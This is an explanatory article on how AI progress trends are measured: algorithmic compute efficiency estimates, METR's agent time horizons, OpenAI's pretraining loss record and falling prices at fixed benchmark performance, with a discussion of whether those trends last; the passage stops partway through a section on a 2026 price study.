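# Compute efficiency and task horizons of language-model agents: how the trends are measured and whether they last

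## The two trends and the units they are stated in

People who follow artificial intelligence often describe its pace with two trends. The computing power, or the money, needed to reach a fixed level of performance keeps falling, and the software tasks that AI systems can finish on their own keep getting longer, measured by the time a skilled person would need to do them. Both trends have looked roughly exponential so far, meaning that the quantity changes by a similar factor each year. Forecasters extend them to guess when AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work, or how soon a small company will be able to train a model that only the largest companies can train today. Their guesses can differ by years, partly because "efficiency" has several meanings and partly because small differences in growth rate compound quickly.

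### Basic terms

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training then adapts the model for particular uses, such as answering questions or reasoning at length before it answers. Inference means running the finished model. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model.

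Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train or run a model. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word, and companies usually charge per million tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once the best models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, it can no longer rank them, and researchers call it saturated. Newer benchmarks have tended to saturate faster. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that machines took 15 years to match people at reading a standard set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and nine months on GLUE (a set of language tests).

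An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and runs it in a loop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps a running record of results called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every result in it comes from a model and a scaffold together, so a better scaffold can raise a score with no change in the model.

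METR states its results as time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the same for an 80% chance. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Tasks of the same length also differ in how likely the agent is to solve them. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always solved one third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as separate one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

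### Where the two measures came from

Both measures address the same complaint, that a benchmark score means little by itself. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, pointed out that researchers usually reported progress as new accuracy records and ignored the compute needed to achieve them. They instead held accuracy fixed at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and measured the training compute needed to reach it. By 2019 a newer design needed 44 times less compute, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

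*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which rates AI by human working time. The METR team credits this idea to the researcher Richard Ngo. They timed skilled people on software tasks and ran models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Task length seemed worth measuring because, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

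Efficiency matters to forecasters because improving it has the same effect as adding hardware. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold, a lab with an unchanged budget can train as though it had ten times as much compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, argues that with fast efficiency gains, human-level AI could arrive much sooner than it would with today's methods, and people with small budgets could gain a dangerous ability shortly after the leading labs do. Time horizons appeal to forecasters because they put GPT-2 and a modern agent on one scale, with landmarks that anyone recognises. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, 167 hours, as one landmark, partly because new employees begin to produce something of value after about that long.

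### Three costs that are easy to confuse

When people say AI is "getting cheaper," they may mean that less compute is needed to train a model of a given ability. They may also mean a fall in price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. Or they may mean that the best system available at the time costs less to use.

Training compute can fall while the cost of running a model rises. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher on benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. But it cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens in its answers.

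The dollar cost of training and the number of operations it takes also fall at different rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier than AlexNet, fell tenfold in about four years. For the same target, entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of a training run from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips all lower the dollar cost without changing the number of operations.

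The cost of the best system can rise even while the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls. OpenAI's plain-language account of the 2020 study described a two-step pattern in which a new ability first takes a great deal of compute to obtain, and refined versions of it then take much less. A customer who always moves to the newest model keeps paying for the first step.

These differences are easy to miss when the numbers are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of efficiency gains, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of them concern training and the third concerns inference, so they are not three independent confirmations of the same fact.

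### Doubling times and what they imply

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. For efficiency, the same number is often given as a halving time, because the compute needed halves whenever efficiency doubles. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. For example, a doubling time of eight months means 1.5 doublings a year, which is growth by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

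| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 8× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× |
| 4.3 months | 6.9× | 48× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 102× |
| 2 months | 64× | 4,096× |

The eight-month rate is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for pretraining compute, and the seven-month rate is METR's original figure for time horizons. The 4.3-month and 3.6-month rates come from METR's later task sets, as reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The two-month rate is the faster of the two headline estimates in MIRI's post.

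Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon today. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will be 108 hours in two years, about two thirds of a working month. If it doubles every 4.3 months, it will be 479 hours, nearly three working months, and if it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 1,000 hours, or six working months. The three-week difference between the last two doubling times changes the result by a factor of two.

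Forecasts have moved for this reason. Kwa and colleagues put a one-month horizon around mid-2029 when they extended their full trend, but in 2027 or even late 2026 when they used only models from 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra started from a horizon of about five hours, assumed a little under two doublings a year, allowed for a possible speed-up, and predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

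An error in a trend's level distorts forecasts less than an error in its slope. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, any milestone would arrive 3.3 doubling times later than forecast. That delay is 23 months if horizons double every seven months and 12 months if they double every 3.6 months, and it is the same for near and distant milestones.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

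The Qwen comparison is a case of catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. Researchers can measure it after the fact from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the efficiency gained in building the best models, and it is much harder to measure because it compares a real training run with a hypothetical one. Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the methods of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data but no new ideas, until they matched the models of 2018. Nobody ran that experiment, and the usual substitute is to train a series of smaller models with the old methods, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger scales.

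Catch-up is likely to be faster because a company that follows can train its model on text written by a stronger model, or train it to imitate that model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. The follower also knows that the goal is reachable. The leading company has no stronger model to learn from unless it has built one itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways for labs with little compute to become more efficient. Two of them, copying rivals' innovations and training on rivals' outputs, mainly help a lab keep up. Only the third, improving algorithms and data faster than richer rivals do, offers a chance of overtaking them. A catch-up rate therefore helps estimate how long only a few companies will have an ability, but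 it is a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

Hernandez and Brown had to use a catch-up figure for efficiency when they estimated the growth in "effective compute", the amount of old-style training that new hardware and methods together were worth. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the catch-up figure, a 25-fold gain in efficiency at AlexNet's level over the same years, and got 7.5 million. They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was more likely too low than too high, because a measure that starts when an ability first appears leaves out the breakthrough that made it possible.

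### What would make a trend "sustained"

A sustained trend should have a steady slope on a logarithmic scale, predict data not yet seen when it was fitted, and hold when the measure or the tasks change.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal factors, so exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is set by the doubling time. If the line bends, even upwards because progress has sped up, the trend has not held and forecasts from the old slope will be wrong. Steps of equal size on this scale can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI, which makes the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good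 y-axis* (2026) argues more broadly that no available scale has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. This is a serious objection to reading the slope as how fast "intelligence" is growing, but a weaker objection to forecasting the horizon itself.

Predicting later results is a harder test of a curve than fitting past ones, because many curves fit the past about equally well. An exponential and the early part of an S-curve look alike, and METR warns that small differences in the data can then produce very different ceilings for the S-curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier AI models only, scores each curve on the models that came afterwards, then adds a data point and repeats. Its main comparison looks six months ahead, so a good score gives some reason to trust a curve's forecast for the next six months,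 but less reason to trust its forecast for the next five years.

The efficiency trend holds under some changes of measure but not others. Hernandez and Brown found a doubling time of 17 months at ResNet-50's level of performance, almost the same as at AlexNet's, but 4 to 6 months for machine translation. Their headline 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes the method for this sensitivity to the exact benchmark and threshold. For time horizons, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. That reanalysis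 kept METR's tasks, and using different tasks can change the results more. Epoch AI found a clear speed-up in progress on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

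## Fits to past models and controlled experiments on training compute

Hernandez and Brown could measure efficiency directly because AlexNet and its successors were small enough to retrain. Nobody can afford to retrain a decade of leading language models, so researchers have mostly relied on published results. They collect the sizes, training data and test scores of old models and fit an equation that divides the improvement between bigger training runs and better methods. Most arguments about efficiency still start from one such fit, published in 2024, and much of the later work examines what its main estimate consists of.

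### A scaling law with a time term

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered records of more than 400 language models that they or others had tested on standard English texts (two collections from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank). For 231 of these models, the records included all the data needed for the fit: the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text and the loss on the test text. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude.

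The starting point was a scaling law, an empirical rule for how loss falls as models grow and read more. Hoffmann and colleagues had published this one in 2022, in work usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger and the third as it reads more, at speeds set by the exponents α and β. Ho and colleagues then let both terms shrink with the calendar as well:

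*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α) × e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^β) × e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the publication date in years, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which better methods reduce the two terms at a fixed model and data size. The time factors have the same effect as extra parameters and extra data. A model from year *Y* reaches the loss that a reference-year design would reach with *N* × e^((*a*/α)(*Y* − *Y*₀)) parameters, which the paper calls effective model size. It doubles every (α/*a*) × ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β/*b*) × ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. For instance, if both quantities doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

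In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. If halving takes eight months, a loss that first required 10^25 FLOP should require an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later. It would require 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the fast end of the interval and 3 × 10^24 at the slow end. These two figures differ by a factor of about eight, even though the equation was fitted to more than 200 models.

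An eight-month doubling is fast for computer science, where Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms were often worth a doubling of computing power every one to two years. Two members of the same team, Erdil and Besiroglu, got a close figure of nine months in 2022 from a similar fit to image classifiers. Even so, the growth of compute over those years improved language models more than better methods did.

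The fit covers only pretraining through 2023, so it leaves out any gains from teaching a finished model to reason at length. It also gives little basis for deciding whether better methods help equally at every scale, a less obvious weakness that turned out to matter a good deal. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit, with an R² of about 0.91 (1 would be perfect). In that version, better methods multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Some of the other versions let the exponents vary, so that newer methods might help more in large runs than in small ones. Those versions typically scored between 0.88 and 0.91, so the historical data barely distinguish the two accounts, even though they lead to quite different expectations.

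### Retraining with the innovations taken out

An ablation experiment tests a component by retraining the model without it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold gain, or a little over 14 halvings, that the 2024 fit implies for 2012 to 2023.

They began with a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and changed its parts one at a time: the activation functions, the way the model encodes word order, the normalization layers, the learning rate schedule, and the optimizer. Each time they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at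 this scale, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Other innovations, which they did not test but estimated from other people's papers, added less than another factor of ten. In total, they could find less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, or fewer than seven of the 14 halvings.

The team's explanation for the rest is that some inventions help more in larger training runs. To test this, they trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs of similar size. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. LSTMs were the standard design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017.

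Both designs improved with compute, but the Transformer improved faster. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

A little algebra shows why the gain has no single value. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as *k*·*C*^(−*p*) for the LSTM and as *m*·*C*^(−*q*) for the Transformer, where *C* is compute. The Transformer then matches an LSTM trained with compute *C* when its own compute is (*m*/*k*)^(1/*q*) × *C*^(*p*/*q*). Dividing *C* by that amount gives the efficiency gain:

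gain = (*k*/*m*)^(1/*q*) × *C*^(1 − *p*/*q*)

If the two exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is a fixed multiplier, as the preferred version of the 2024 fit assumes. If *q* is larger than *p*, the gain grows with compute for as long as the curves hold. For example, if *p* is nine tenths of *q*, each thousandfold increase in compute doubles the gain. Such growth would not be unusual for an algorithm. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of over 100 algorithm families by Sherry and Thompson, who found that better algorithms mattered more as the problems got larger.

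By contrast, a Transformer with an early-style recipe and one with modern parts had nearly the same exponent, so the refinements made after 2017 improved compute efficiency by about the same factor at every size the team tried.

When Gundlach and colleagues extended all their curves to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from a change in how developers split a compute budget between model size and training data. A 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had favoured large models and relatively little text, but the Chinchilla work showed that model and data should grow together. The remaining changes contributed a combined factor of about 2.6.

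A factor of 3,360 is only 15% of 22,000, but it covers nearly 12 of the 14 halvings, which are the fairer unit because gains multiply. A factor of 6.5 remains unaccounted for. The team left out better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens), which the literature puts at 1.68, and better data selection, which it puts at up to 3, because the team thought those estimates too uncertain. Multiplying in both at full value would close most of the gap, though the ablations give reason not to simply multiply gains together.

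The exact numbers are very uncertain. The team's fits start at 10^16 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2023 used more than 10^25, so the curves span about nine orders of magnitude. Over that range, an error of 0.05 in the exponent of the gain changes the result by a factor of nearly three. The direction of the finding is more certain, because the gap between the two designs widened within the range the team tested.

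If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what the 2024 fit recorded as steady invention was growth in compute budgets. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, so a single invention whose value rises with scale would look like continuous progress even without further ideas. The measured rate also depends on the baseline, since efficiency seems to rise exponentially relative to the LSTM but much of that rise disappears relative to an early Transformer. Developers with small budgets also gain much less from the Transformer than those with large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, who argued on statistical grounds alone that the link between compute and measured efficiency may have inflated the historical estimate by about a factor of ten.

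This distorts a current estimate less when researchers measure more often. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design multiplies compute efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who compares methods across that whole range will attribute to the method a lot of the gain that came from scale. But Davidson thinks that AI companies probably compare their new methods with recent ones every few months, and scale changes too little in that time to matter much. On that view, the problem is serious for an 11-year historical fit but minor for labs' internal figures, which labs do not publish.

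### Better data and faster recipes

Architecture is the easiest part of training to ablate, but other parts may have improved more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one openly published model recipe and one public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. The training text varied, so they could not compare losses and instead scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

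At the largest budget, six years of better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. The two effects hardly interacted, and a simple sum of them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they make a factor of about 44, or a doubling of compute efficiency every 13 months. The 2024 fit would have predicted a factor of about 500 over the same six years. Some of that shortfall would be expected if the largest gains only appear in large runs, and some may come from measuring benchmark scores instead of loss.

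Patel and Han caution that the ratio of 12 to 3.7 could be quite different for the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Small tests also undervalue the recipes, because much architecture research has gone into making large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting the model into memory, and these problems don't arise in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

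The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, offers another view of training recipes at small scale. Entrants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on fixed hardware as quickly as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes by January 2025, then fell much more slowly for the rest of that year. This 15-fold drop in eight months is far faster than the rate in any historical fit, but the starting recipe was untuned, and early entrants could adopt improvements that already existed elsewhere. Entrants can also save time with code that uses the chips better, which does not reduce the number of operations. The list of records includes only the ideas that worked, so it does not show how many failed or how much effort each success took.

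*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions what makes up the familiar figure of about threefold growth in compute efficiency a year, and these experiments justify the question. The figure is an average over 2012 to 2023, a period with one very large design change (the Transformer), two or three moderate gains and many small ones. It describes that period well enough, but it is weak evidence that progress will continue at a constant rate, because nobody knows when another change as large as the Transformer will come.

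### Catch-up estimates of 16 to 60 times a year

MIRI estimates far faster catch-up progress, using a simpler method than a scaling law. For each score on an index of model capability, it selects the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to their compute against release date. The median slope across scores is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average is 60-fold.

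| Estimate | What stays fixed | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Image-classification accuracy | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Scores on easy benchmarks, small models | 1.9× | 13 months |
| MIRI, 2023–2025, median | Score on a capability index | 16× | 3 months |
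| MIRI, 2023–2025, weighted average | Score on a capability index | 60× | 2 months |

Under the 2024 fit, matching the performance of a 10^25 FLOP training run one year later takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If compute efficiency improves 16-fold a year, it takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and if it improves 60-fold a year, 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Part of the gap is real and expected, because MIRI's figures cover the finished model and so include post-training, distillation and everything else learned from stronger models, none of which the 2024 fit was meant to capture. A more damaging objection from critics is that the estimate depends heavily on a few inefficiently trained models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok. Suppose the first model to reach some score used five times more compute than it needed with the methods of its day. If methods then improve threefold in a year, the next efficient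 model will appear to be 15 times more efficient, but six sevenths of the compute saved will be compute that the first developer could have avoided using with existing methods.

The objection weakens the case for 60 times a year more than the case for a rate well above 3. The two Qwen models that MIRI compared show a tenfold saving in seven and a half months, or about 40 times a year, and neither is on the critics' list. But they are one hand-picked pair from one company. With so few models at each score, whether the estimate is 16 or 60 depends on how one averages the slopes, and the data do not show which is right.

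### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All of these estimates rest on public models or small experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI released a series of losses for its own base models (models after pretraining and before post-training), which outsiders had not had before. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

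This measure is called log-perplexity, and it is the *L* in the scaling law. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

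METR fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to about ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

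A ratio like this is sensitive to its denominator, and a straight line describes the slow segment poorly. At 0.022 a year, the total fall from GPT-3.5 to February 2026 would be 0.07 to 0.09, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that models then changed little over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The record therefore looks more like a drop, a long plateau and another drop than a slow trend that became a fast one.

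Some of the plateau might be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the whole curve is a product of the measurement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

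The text is also all code from OpenAI's own codebase. Because this code is private, it is unlikely to have leaked into other training data. But recent models train on more code than older ones did, and a model can get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked how much the choice of text matters by testing 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights on new text that none of them could have trained on. Losses on code, on web pages and on a mixed collection rose and fell together. This makes the objection less worrying, though OpenAI's models could still differ from the open ones in this respect.

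Models with similar pretraining loss can also differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ivanov found that, at a fixed loss, the open models' scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, the ECI, rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. An efficiency estimate based on loss alone would therefore miss about half of the improvement.

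In 2026 the mismatch is reversed. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor a similar METR index has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that OpenAI's models were improving at this while their losses stayed flat. If they are right, the plateau in loss hid real progress, and the recent drop in loss overstates how much total progress has sped up.

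### Whether more compute could explain the drop

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, not training compute. Efficiency is the loss reached with a given amount of compute, so readers cannot tell from the chart whether any improvement came from better methods or bigger runs. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the x-axis.

As a rough estimate, suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, close to what the Chinchilla fit implies for ordinary text. The unavoidable part, *E*, is unknown for OpenAI's code. If *E* is 0.2, going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 without better methods takes about five times as much compute. If *E* is 0.5, it takes about 20 times as much. Compute budgets that grow by a factor of 4.1 a year would increase nearly 70-fold in three years. On these assumptions, ordinary growth in compute could have produced the whole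 fall, and the plateau is the odd part of the record. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. With an exponent of −0.05, even an *E* of 0.2 would require more than 100 times the compute.

Consistent with this, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problems in early 2026. By gw's account, OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated research at once and had enough unused computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. The timing agrees with a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw considers this the explanation that others must improve on, though not a certain one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of the report.

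The backlog explanation deserves that status because it relies only on what was already roughly known about OpenAI. If it is right, the steep part of the curve should flatten once the company has used up its delayed improvements and spare capacity. A lasting change in the pace of research would instead keep the curve steep through the next few models.

Anthropic's figures give it some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test sets, so their loss levels are not comparable. But only OpenAI's loss plateaued, which suggests that a good part of the sevenfold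 change is specific to OpenAI and a smaller part reflects the field as a whole.

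## Price records for a fixed level of performance

Outsiders have to estimate how much compute a company used to train a model, but they can look up what it charges to use the model. Companies post their prices, the Internet Archive keeps old price lists, and several groups run the same benchmarks on each new model. Anyone can use these records to calculate how fast the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen. Price measures efficiency less directly than a count of operations does, because it includes the seller's profit or loss as well as the cost of the chips.

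### Building a price series

An analyst picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of that price over time. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI did this for many scores. One was GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A model joined the series only if it scored at least 33% and cost less than every earlier model that had done so. Six models qualified. Their prices, which count input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens, were:

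| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The line fitted to the natural logarithm of the price falls by about 3.7 a year, which means the price falls by a factor of e^3.7, or about 40, each year. But the prices don't follow the line closely. Most of the decline came in eleven weeks of early 2024, including a twelvefold drop in a single week, and the price barely moved for the rest of that year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a fall of about 26-fold a year.

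### Price per token and the size of the bill

A customer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. For example, if an old model costs $4 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, the answer costs 0.4 cents. If a new model costs $1 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses 3,000 tokens, its answer costs 0.3 cents. The customer's bill falls by only 25% even though the price per token falls by 75%.

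A series based on token prices can also err in the opposite direction, showing an increase when the cost of reaching a given score has fallen. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. The total cost fell roughly threefold, which implies that GPT-5.2's price per token was about three times as high.

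### Declines of 9 to 900 times a year

Epoch AI's 2025 study covered six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (programming), two sets of mathematics problems, and Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

The slowest declines were at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Matching its MMLU score cost $2.00 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.07 in October 2024. The fastest decline was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and is based on four models released over seven months. The price dropped from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 63. The factor of 900 is roughly what that pace would produce over a full year, but the data don't show that it lasted that long.

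The fastest price drops were also the most recent. When Epoch AI removed all data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from a factor of 50 to a factor of 200 per year, even though models had reached some of the scores earlier. Epoch AI took this as a sign of acceleration but was less sure that the fastest declines would last.

The study measured price per token, so it left out reasoning models, which write far more tokens than other models. Epoch AI checked six of the trends by recalculating them from the full cost of running the benchmark. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the token price fell by a factor of 400 a year and the full cost by a factor of 200. That is reassuring for the models in the study, but by 2025 the strongest models were reasoning models. In 2026 Epoch AI described the study as less than ideal evidence, because it left out reasoning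 models and because the benchmarks were probably unusually easy to train for.

### *The Price of Progress*

A later study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), estimates the full cost of running each model on a benchmark. (Hans Gundlach is also the first author of the ablation study of training methods.) It multiplies the model's price per token by the number of tokens the model used when Epoch AI ran it on that benchmark. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what they cost. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, has 21 prices for 19 models. The third benchmark, OTIS Mock AIME, consists of practice problems for a mathematics competition.

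For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error

*Price* is the cost of running the benchmark once, and *t* is the date in years. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 96% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. β₂ measures how the price changes with time among models with the same score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

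The main results come from models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

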